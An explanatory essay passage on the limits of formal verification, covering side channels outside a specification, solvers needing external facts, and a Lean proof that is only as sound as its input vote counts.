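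Even a good specification describes only part of the world. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. For example, a developer might prove that a password program accepts the right password and rejects all others. If the program takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letters are correct, an attacker can still work out the password by timing the rejections, because the specification didn't mention time. The essay, written by an advocate of formal methods, treats this as a reason to be clear about what they cover. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives the difficulty more weight and finds substantial gaps at every stage between the properties people want and the reality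 they care about.

Rules that people have written, such as tax law, returns policies and train timetables, are already partly formal, and a solver can apply them exactly once someone has translated them. The facts of each case still have to come from outside the solver. It can calculate the tax on an income of $60,000, but it cannot check whether the taxpayer earned that amount.

For most everyday factual questions, nearly all the evidence has to come from outside sources. The survey of formal methods for fact-checking covers 121 works and concludes that the formal tools exist but few people have applied them to this purpose. One reason may be that fact-checkers deal with claims that axioms can't settle, such as when someone was born, what a minister said last week or who won an election.

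Lean can still prove that a candidate won, given the right assumptions. Suppose a county reports 5,210 votes for Ortiz and 4,980 for Shaw. A user can enter the counts as axioms, add the rule that the candidate with more votes wins, and get a formal proof that Ortiz won. Lean has checked only that 5,210 is greater than 4,980. If the user had swapped the counts by mistake, Lean would have accepted a proof that Shaw won.
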